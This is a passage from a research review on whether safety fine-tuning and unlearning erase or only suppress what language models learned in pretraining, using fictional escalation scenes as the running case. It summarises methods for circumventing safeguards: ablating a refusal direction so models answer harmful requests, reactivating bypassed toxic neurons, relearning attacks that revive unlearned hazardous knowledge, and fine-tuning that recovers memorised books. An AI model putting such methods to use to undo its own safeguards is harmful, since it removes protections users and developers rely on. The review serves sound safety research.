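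|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

Most of the safety gain came from the written decision. When Ma and colleagues removed it and kept the assessment, safety on the hand-written test fell below that of the original Llama model. They also compared the trained model with an untrained one that followed the same three steps. The two models differed throughout the assessment, and most near the decision, but once the decision was written, they produced much the same reply.

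This is a large gain in safety, but it doesn't much change how the model writes when it complies. A model that had learned to escalate scenes could still escalate them just as much. The trained models also refused roughly two to four times as many harmless prompts as the originals, which users of a fiction-writing app would notice.

### Refusal as a direction inside the network

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the hidden states. Each hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's hidden states over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. They did this at several places in the network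 and kept the direction that best controlled refusal.

Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests that they would normally have refused. The models had therefore kept the ability to write the harmful answers, as expected if refusal training suppresses that ability.

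At least one model had another safeguard besides the refusal direction. With that direction removed and no safety instructions, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of requests on a standard test. Adding its usual safety instructions reduced this to 22.6 per cent. For Qwen 7B, the default instructions made little difference.

Later papers found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions for safety and content policy were similar to one another, and pushing a model along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off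 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the refusals share, with additional features that shape how the model words each kind. A single direction is therefore a good approximation for turning refusal up or down, but it doesn't fully describe how a model refuses.

Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful even with its refusal suppressed. A model writing the story about the hedge might similarly represent the coming fight as violent and write it anyway.

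Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from instructions, though, not from scenes. They did not test whether it becomes more active as a story grows more violent. If it stayed inactive while the neighbours progressed from sarcasm to shoving, it is not obvious how refusal training could interrupt the escalation. If it rose steadily, developers could use it as a signal.

### Toxic components that training leaves in place

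Refusal is only one result of safety fine-tuning. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a model that learned to continue text less offensively without refusing anything. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 units, called neurons, that together add

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

to the hidden state. Here vᵢ is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and mᵢ is how active neuron i is at that point in the text. Some vectors make particular words more likely. The researchers identified 128 that were most closely associated with toxic language. Some of these promoted insults, and at least one promoted sexual words.

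They then used direct preference optimization on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke offensive text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between each vector before and after training (1 means they point the same way). The neurons became less active because many tiny changes elsewhere in the network shifted the hidden states away from the regions that activated them. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the toxic components without removing them, and they could make the model toxic again by reactivating those components.

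Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). For each model, they identified the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity and set their activity in the original model to the levels found after training. If the explanation were complete, this alone should have reduced toxicity about as much as the training did. The change produced 23.9 per cent of the training's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral 7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

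Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the hidden state away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. The original explanation, that the model bypasses a few components, was therefore incomplete, especially for the larger models. But the finding that the stored vectors hardly change held in all four models. Yang and colleagues think this stability is probably due to the KL penalty.

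This is some of the most direct evidence that preference training can change output while leaving pretrained material in the weights. It applies more clearly to vocabulary than to scripts, because a vector that promotes swear words doesn't encode an order of events. Many tiny changes can also add up, as they did to reduce toxicity, so they could disrupt a sequence that depends on several parts of the network working together. The training was also brief, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments internal representations began to decay only after much longer fine-tuning.

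### What the training method changes

Developers can teach refusal in several ways, and the choice affects where in the network refusal arises. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with each of three methods: plain example answers, example answers that reasoned about safety first, and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers, and the second is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

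| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Example answers | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

In all three models, training on plain examples led to more harmful answers and more needless refusals than either alternative. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because preference training used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used about 20,000.

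To locate refusal, Nguyen and colleagues measured how strongly individual components affected it. In Llama trained on plain examples, the largest effect came from one attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. This head worked against refusal, and its influence was less than half as strong after preference training. When Llama was trained on reasoning examples, one late layer had the dominant effect, whereas preference training spread the effect more widely. In Gemma, refusal was spread evenly over many components after training on either plain examples or preference pairs.

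No method gave all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety that can be strengthened without harming general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. The researchers studied only models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and did not study reinforcement learning on the models' own answers, so results may differ for larger commercial models.

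A refusal mechanism spread widely through the network may still affect only the first words of a reply. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how far into a reply each method's effect lasted, so their results do not show whether any of the methods would change the later part of a scene.

### From refusing a request to writing a scene

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse recognisably harmful requests, but an escalating scene may not contain one. Suppose a user writes that her character folds her arms and looks at the hedge, and the model has a neighbour raise his voice. She then writes that her character stands her ground, and the model has him jab a finger at her. Neither of her messages asks for violence, so checking each one separately would be unlikely to trigger a filter or a refusal.

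The model's replies are also hard to tell apart by their openings. A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word, so training can prevent the harmful answer by changing that word. But a peaceful reply and a violent one could both begin with the neighbour putting down his shears. The acceptable and unacceptable versions of the steamy story in *SpecEval* shared their first sentence. Training that mainly changes the first few tokens could do little to favour one version over the other.

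Shallow refusal therefore explains how an escalation script could go unchecked, but it doesn't show whether the model has one. Where safety training has changed little, the chat model continues a scene roughly as the base model would. If the base model usually ends quarrels with an apology, the chat model will too. Pretraining also teaches restrained patterns, as Qi and colleagues' experiment with refusal openings illustrates, and these can persist as easily as violent ones.

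Their figures for harmful continuations do not transfer directly to role-play either. The researchers supplied the start of a single reply, but a role-play has many replies, and the model can change course at the start of each. Heated text from earlier turns could influence the model in a similar way to a supplied opening, but that needs separate measurement. Safety fine-tuning can also teach more than refusal. The toxicity training that Lee and colleagues studied changed how a model continued ordinary text, and similar training on stories might reduce escalation without any refusals.

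Ma and colleagues' method comes closer to what a scene requires, because the model considers the whole conversation before each reply. But their harmful conversations all had a harmful aim that the model could detect. The user in the hedge story has no such aim, so the model could correctly judge her intentions harmless and still escalate the conflict itself. The model also needs more options than complying or refusing, since the best reply here would probably continue the story and let one of the neighbours go indoors.

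Researchers could adapt the token-by-token comparison to test for scripts. They could measure the probability that the base and chat models each assign to a shove coming next, both in scenes that build gradually to shouting and in scenes that open with it. If the base model gave the shove a higher probability after the gradual build, it would have learned something like an escalation script. If the chat model showed the same difference, safety training would have left the script in place. If the base model showed no difference, there would be no script at that point for safety training to remove.

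## Unlearning, and how quickly unlearned material returns

Unlearning aims to leave a model as if it had never trained on certain material, which is a more ambitious goal than that of refusal training. Privacy law and copyright disputes drive much of the research, because retraining a large model without one author's books costs too much. If methods designed to remove material only suppress it, ordinary safety fine-tuning, which doesn't aim at removal, probably leaves even more of a model's escalation scripts intact.

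### Forget sets, retain sets and two losses

An unlearning method starts from a forget set, the text the model should lose, such as a novel, and a retain set, the text it should keep, such as general knowledge or other novels. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the goal as a model whose output is as close as possible to that of a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Developers rarely have such a retrained model to copy, so they train towards a simpler objective.

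Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for the text so far and y for the continuation that appears in the forget set. The model gives that continuation the probability π_θ(y | x). Ordinary training raises this probability, while gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

L_GA = average of log π_θ(y | x) over the forget set.

A logarithm has no lower limit, so this training has no natural end. It can always push the probability closer to zero, and it often ruins the rest of the model on the way. Developers therefore usually add a term for the retain set:

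L = L_forget + λ · L_retain.

L_forget is the loss on the forget set, such as L_GA. L_retain is either the usual prediction error on the retain set or the KL divergence from the original model on that set, and λ is the weight on L_retain.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the damage in another way. It adapts direct preference optimization by treating the forget set as rejected answers, with no preferred answers to set against them:

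L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β · log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]).

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning, r is the ratio in square brackets, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the strength of the push by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the two methods are identical. If β is 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once the passage is a hundred times less likely than it was before unlearning, and the model almost stops changing.

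Both losses depend only on the probability of the output, so a model can satisfy them without losing whatever in the network encodes the passage. Ren and colleagues class both methods as attempts to remove material, but report growing evidence that such methods often suppress it instead.

### Making a model forget Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They found that gradient ascent works poorly on stories. Penalising the word "Harry" after "my name is" mostly damages the model's knowledge of how people introduce themselves. Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

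They wanted to know what a model that had never trained on the books would predict at each point, and they estimated this in two ways. They trained a copy of the model further on the books until it brought up Harry Potter at the slightest hint. Tokens whose scores rose in this copy were probably tied to the books. They also had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the series, about 1,500 in all, with ordinary substitutes. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". The original model then made its predictions on the translated text. The two estimates combine into one score for each possible next token:

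v_generic = v_translated − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_translated).

v_translated is the original model's score on the translated text, v_reinforced is the further-trained copy's score on the real text, and α was 5. Suppose the text so far has Harry going back to class, where he sees someone. "Ron" scores 7 on the translated text and 9 in the copy, while "his" scores 6 and 5. "Ron" would have won on the translated text alone, but the formula reduces it to −3 and leaves "his" at 6, so "his" becomes the target. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the model on the real text with these targets. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, against 184,000 for the original pretraining.

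When asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the new model proposed a talking cat and a dragon. On 300 prompts based on the books, its familiarity score, which GPT-4 helped to assign, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven general tests fell by less than three percentage points. In a few cases the model still revealed knowledge of the books, such as when it included Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could look for more of these leaks.

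### What the model still knew

Some of the tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) favoured the method. The unlearned model remained less familiar with Harry Potter than the original in Spanish and Russian, and it revealed less than the original model did when told to act as if it had never heard of him.

On trivia, however, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and almost as well on questions with two options. Simple classifiers trained on the two models' hidden states were also equally good at picking out the right answers to easy questions. Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to stop continuing the books' prose, and their familiarity score measured much the same thing. A developer who counted fights in a model's stories could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the model had unlearned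 escalation, because it might stop writing the fight but still represent that one was coming.

Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, roughly a tenth of the series. This brought its familiarity with the series close to the original model's. But Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that some of the test questions could be answered from those sentences, so the model might have been learning the answers afresh.

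### Retraining on text that lacks the answer

Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the answers out of the retraining text. They trained Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels and fan discussions, then applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method. They retrained the model on some of the same material after removing every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". After brief unlearning, the model supplied her name again in more than 70 per cent of tests. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover.

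They also had a model memorise an excerpt from the fifth novel and then unlearn it. Retraining on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, with no text from the excerpt, brought back much of the wording, especially after gradient ascent or NPO.

Their simplest experiment is the one most like unlearning a script. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" in several places, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Then they briefly retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often "Anthony Mark" came back.

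| Length of retraining | Pair had occurred once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning made both names improbable but did not break the link between them, so restoring the first also restored the second. The more often the model had seen the pair, the faster the pair returned. If shouting and fighting are linked in the same way, fine-tuning a model on heated arguments that never turn violent could also bring back the fights it had unlearned. Scenes vary much more than a pair of names, though, and a link between two events might not behave like a link between two words.

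Researchers disagree about which retraining text brings material back. Hu and colleagues found that related text worked best. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons of related and unrelated text had given some models more training than others. With equal training, meaningless filler text revived answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry did. In another test, a model had unlearned facts about ten invented authors, including their names. Retraining the model on questions about those authors' birthplaces or occupations revived few of the names, while retraining it on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same wording revived far more.

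Yoon and colleagues measured similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, so their finding concerns wording and may not extend to plot structure. If it does, training on harmless role-play logs could revive an unlearned script because the logs have the same format as violent ones. But they also found that rewriting the forget set in many different forms before unlearning made the result more durable. Quarrels in fiction already take many forms, so an unlearned script might be hard to revive.

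### Facts that reveal nothing about each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter test. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After making Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, they retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. They calculated

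recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original,

where A_unlearned is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining, and A_original is the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods tested, provided the method left the model's other abilities largely intact. In one test, stronger unlearning cut performance on other questions to 25 per cent, and retraining still brought back most of the unlearned facts.

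The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 60 per cent and the unlearned one recovered to 53, the recovery rate would be 88 per cent, but the model would have regained 80 per cent of what it knew beyond guessing.

Deeb and Roger also tested randomly generated birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods held up much better on these, with recovery rates below 35 per cent. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31 per cent on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, so the retraining gave little information about them. The contrast suggests that pretrained material is harder to remove than material added later, although they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. An escalation script learned from novels in pretraining may therefore be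 harder to remove than one that a company added by fine-tuning on role-play logs.

Similar results have appeared with other methods and models. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining a small Llama model on a tenth of the forget set raised its accuracy on the rest from zero to over 60 per cent in the worst case.

### Why it comes back so fast

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on hidden states in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Across a set of texts, hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions (the dominant components) and only slightly along many others (the minor components). In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

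They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change in component k that retraining reverses:

recovery of component k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T).

σ_k² is the variance of the hidden states along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 90 per cent, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 2 per cent. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear and assumes that the retraining text varies along the same main directions as the forget set.

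This would make it hard to unlearn an escalation script permanently. Directions that most stories share are probably dominant, so training on ordinary fiction might be enough to restore what unlearning changed in them. However, Xiao and colleagues tested facts, not stories.

### Methods that are meant to last

Xiao and colleagues used their explanation to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the hidden states before calculating the loss. They added MCU to two existing methods: RMU, which pushes the hidden states towards a random target, and MLP Breaking, which makes the output of certain layers as unlike the original as possible. They also tried it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge after unlearning and then retraining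 on separate questions. The original model scored 57.6 per cent.

| Unlearning method | Alone | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |

MCU alone made little difference. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, it kept accuracy not far above guessing, and the model lost almost none of its general knowledge.

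JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average. Unlike the KL divergence, it has an upper limit. It also pushes only gently at first, when the model gives "No idea" almost no probability, so training can continue for longer without wrecking the model.

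Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 questions about lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every paraphrase of the question. Before unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly. The table gives the percentage after unlearning, and then after retraining on either unrelated text or the retain set, which covered the same historical topics.

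| Method and length of unlearning | After unlearning | After unrelated text | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set, 400 steps | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Unlearning with JensUn looked complete after 200 steps, but nearly a quarter of the facts returned when the model was trained on related questions. Doubling the amount of unlearning prevented this. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained a model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the other three topics had reached only 15 per cent.

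These results are the best evidence against the view that unlearned material is always easy to recover. They are weaker evidence that the material was erased. Ren and colleagues classify training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression, and suppression that is very hard to reverse would produce the same figures as erasure. Singh and colleagues also chose obscure facts, which have fewer connections to the rest of a model's knowledge than Harry Potter does.

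Later tests give mixed results. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes JensUn in its comparisons and reports that retraining on harmless text did not bring the material back after unlearning with a version called JensUn++. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) covers fourteen methods and Llama 3 models of three sizes. As the amount of retraining grew, the existing methods moved towards full recovery of the material, while the paper's own method stayed well below it. But the paper's own method was scored with different evaluation code from the others. In all these cases, the favourable result comes from the method's own developers.

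Researchers still use fiction to test unlearning. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) removed all measurable word-for-word recall of Harry Potter text from a Llama 2 model. Their method freezes the original weights and trains an add-on equal to about 0.2 per cent of the parameters. Switching the add-on off restores the original model, which they count as a practical advantage. The books are therefore only suppressed on the definitions used here, however well the model scores.

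### Leaving the material out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers observed no harm to unrelated abilities.

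The large contrast with Deeb and Roger's 628 facts supports using relearning speed as a test of suppression, at least for specialised knowledge.

Filtering pretraining data can't change a model that has already been trained, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. In role-play, the prompt is the scene, so a user who wrote a heated quarrel would supply much of what the filter had removed.

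### Novels that came back after fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that post-training can hide memorized fiction comes from a study of copyright. Companies train their models not to reproduce books at length. To test whether the models still retained the books, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, much as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries from books not used in the fine-tuning.

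For each passage of 300 to 500 words, the researchers generated 100 attempts and looked for runs of at least five consecutive words that matched the book. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's matches covered about 7 per cent of each book on average, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, models reproduced much of the work of more than 30 unrelated authors, including single runs of over 460 words. Runs of at least 50 words from fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

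The averages call for some caution because, in the tests on other authors, about 77 per cent of the matching words fell in runs of only five to nine words, and a model given 100 attempts has many chances to produce a common phrase. But comparisons with unrelated books showed that the level of matching expected by chance was well below the results, and chance cannot explain runs of several hundred words.

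Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little, so practice at expanding summaries was not enough. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels worked because they were almost certainly in the pretraining data, and training on them revived what the models had learned from it.

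Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct comparison because Meta released both the base model and the post-trained one. The base model's output matched up to 92 per cent of a book. Post-training reduced the share to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Fine-tuning also recovered text from two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

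This strongly supports the third link in the claim about fiction, that what models learn from it survives fine-tuning, but only for memorised passages. Some of those passages come from sexual and violent novels. Google's recitation filter stopped Gemini's output for several books, including *Fifty Shades of Grey* and *A Game of Thrones*. The post-training that hid the passages was not meant to make models unlearn them, so the study doesn't show that the best unlearning methods would fail in the same way.

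Reciting a scene is also not the same as having a script that applies to other situations. A model that reproduces a chapter in which a quarrel becomes a fight may not apply that order of events to a new quarrel, such as one between neighbours over a hedge. One result does suggest that memorised passages are not isolated from each other. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described, and these passages tended to resemble the summary. A new scene that resembled a famous one could perhaps lead a model to reproduce the famous scene's wording in the same way.

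### What carries over to an escalation script

An escalation script is harder to isolate for unlearning than a fact or a passage. A developer can put *Coraline* in a forget set and check whether the model still recites it, but an escalation script is spread over countless stories, and no collection of texts contains only the script. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the distinctive names in Harry Potter had made their task easier, and they were unsure whether their method could remove more abstract material such as ideas. The neighbours' quarrel has no distinctive names like Hogwarts to replace with generic ones. GPT-4 could change "shoved" to "nudged", but the scene would still escalate.

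The losses would also act on the wrong material. Suppose a developer put a thousand brawl scenes in the forget set and ran gradient ascent. Most of the words in a brawl are ordinary, and most of its steps, such as a sarcastic reply or a raised voice, also occur in comedies, courtroom dramas and quarrels that end in an apology. A retain set of such scenes would protect them, but it would also protect most of the escalation script, leaving only what happens after the shouting for training to change.

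It would be hard even to tell whether the unlearning had worked. Deeb and Roger's test depends on facts that reveal nothing about each other, so they say it cannot cover general capabilities. But retraining a model on fights between neighbours would teach it something about fights between pirates. Any model that can write a quarrel and a fight is also close to being able to write one after the other, so it might learn an escalation script quickly even if unlearning had erased the old one. A quick return would therefore prove little without a comparison model that had never trained on escalating stories.

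No known study has tried to unlearn an escalation script and then checked whether it returned, and the existing evidence is mixed. The steps of a script that occurs in thousands of novels should be linked at least as strongly as "Anthony" and "Mark", which suggests that the script would return quickly. But Liu and colleagues found that models reproduced popular books more fully than obscure ones, probably in part because of exact repetition. A script never repeats exactly, so it may return more slowly.

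Erasure may also be the wrong goal for a company that sells interactive fiction, since its users want some quarrels to end in fights. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making material hard enough to reach. Such a company would benefit from measuring how much ordinary role-play fine-tuning a model can undergo before its neutral scenes start turning violent again.

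## Whether current models escalate when measured

Researchers can measure whether a model escalates from what it writes, without knowing how the developer trained it. One method is to score the user's message and the model's reply on the same severity scale, then check which is higher. Hu, Wei and Atluri did this at Microsoft with two OpenAI models, gpt-4 and gpt-5.1, in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026).

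### One message, one reply

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 short prompts covering sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm at four levels of severity: safe, low, medium and high. Each prompt went to one of the two models with no other instructions and with content filters off. Annotators then scored prompts and replies independently. They rated 61 per cent of replies less severe than their prompts, 36 per cent equally severe, and 3.2 per cent (40 replies) more severe.

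These overall rates depend on the mix of prompts, because a reply cannot score lower than a safe prompt or higher than a high-severity one. The counts are easier to interpret when split by prompt type.

| Prompt | Number | Reply less severe | Equally severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 396 | not possible | 364 (91.9%) | 32 (8.1%) |
| Low, medium or high | 854 | 763 (89.3%) | 83 (9.7%) | 8 (0.9%) |

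For most of the harmful prompts, the models' replies were less harmful than the prompt. But of the 40 replies that were more harmful than their prompts, 32 were to safe prompts, a category that would include a conversation about a hedge. About one safe prompt in twelve led to a reply with some harmful content.

Of these 32 rises, 29 reached only the low level, three reached medium and none reached high. In one of the medium cases, the user stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument of early modern Europe, and the model explained how it injured people, as an encyclopedia might. This exchange had no scene to escalate, and a higher score does not always mean that the model did something wrong.

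Sexual content persisted most often, with 24.9 per cent of sexual prompts getting a sexual reply. The equivalent rate for the other categories was 7 to 11 per cent. The reply usually stayed at the same level as the prompt.

Violence had the largest share of what Hu and colleagues call drift. Of the 33 violent replies, 14 (42.4 per cent) answered prompts that contained no violence, whereas 19.0 per cent of sexual replies answered prompts with no sexual content. The gap was smaller when measured per prompt, with violent replies following 1.4 per cent of non-violent prompts and sexual replies following 1.0 per cent of non-sexual ones. The shares differ mostly because sexual prompts drew so many sexual replies.

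The researchers also gave 600 public prompts to six models from several companies. The share of replies that raised the severity ranged from 3.5 per cent for gpt-4.1 to 9.7 per cent for grok-4. These rates are rough because GPT-5, rather than people, scored the replies. When the researchers tested GPT-5 on the replies that people had scored, only about a quarter of its harmful labels were correct, and it missed about half of the harmful content.

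### From one reply to twenty

A role-play has many replies, so even a low rate could add up. If each reply has the same independent probability p of raising the severity, the chance of at least one rise in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 3.2 per cent, the chance of at least one such reply in 20 is about 48 per cent. The chance is about 81 per cent at the 8.1 per cent rate for safe prompts, and about 24 per cent at the 1.4 per cent rate for violent replies to non-violent prompts.

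None of these figures is an estimate for real conversations. The annotators wrote their prompts to cover every category and level, not to resemble ordinary use, and each exchange ended after one reply.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem because it rules out an escalation script, in which one rise makes the next more likely. If the replies were independent, three rises in a row, enough to go from safe to high one level at a time, would have a probability of about 1 in 30,000 and would occur in at most about 1 in 1,700 conversations of 20 replies. With the same average rate per reply, a model with an escalation script could produce these runs far more often, while a model that pulled back after every rise would almost never reach the high level, a difference that tests of single replies cannot detect.

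### Fiction that stays too calm

Researchers who measure model-written stories mostly find too little conflict. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares synopses of 819 recent films with synopses by GPT-4, which was given the films' titles, genres and opening situations, with the names changed. Trained annotators analysed 440 of the human and machine synopses.

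Two kinds of plot that end in ruin made up 24 per cent of the human stories but 3 per cent of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also introduced the major setback and the climax too early and spent less time on them. Its stories were less emotionally intense than the human ones, and the gap widened in the second half, where an escalating story should build towards its worst moment.

Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have pushed GPT-4 towards happy outcomes, but they had no base model to compare it with. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the base version of the open model OLMo 32B with the versions after each of three stages of post-training. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through, had each version write the rest, and used a classifier to assign an emotion to every sentence.

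| Who continued the story | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Original author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Model after all post-training | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors. Li and colleagues think this is probably because emotionally charged genres are over-represented in web text. Post-training then reduced conflict to well below the human level. This fits the claim that pretraining gives a model a strong pull towards conflict and that later training hides it. But the researchers did not try to bring the pull back, so later training may equally have erased it.

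The classifier also measured how often conflict occurred, not whether it grew. A continuation could be 47 per cent conflict throughout without the conflict getting any worse, so the base model may have tended to write angry scenes without having learned an escalation script.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with an active escalation script in the finished model, because such a script should make the model's output depend heavily on how heated the story already is. The researchers also used two collections of stories by non-professional writers, which were much calmer than the *New Yorker* stories. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least intense collections in the human endings, but by only 3.3 points in the finished model's endings. The model therefore wrote at nearly the same intensity whichever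 collection it was continuing. However, these are averages over whole collections and could hide differences between individual scenes.

Part of the drop may come from the prompt format, since the base model received only the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. The drop was also smaller in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, where post-training cut the combined share on *New Yorker* stories from 55–68 per cent to 33–39 per cent, slightly below the original authors' 41 per cent.

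*Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes a study in which Rettberg and Wigers had one model write 11,800 stories from a single prompt. In the great majority, someone in a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. Elkins hypothesises that safety training may discourage conflict.

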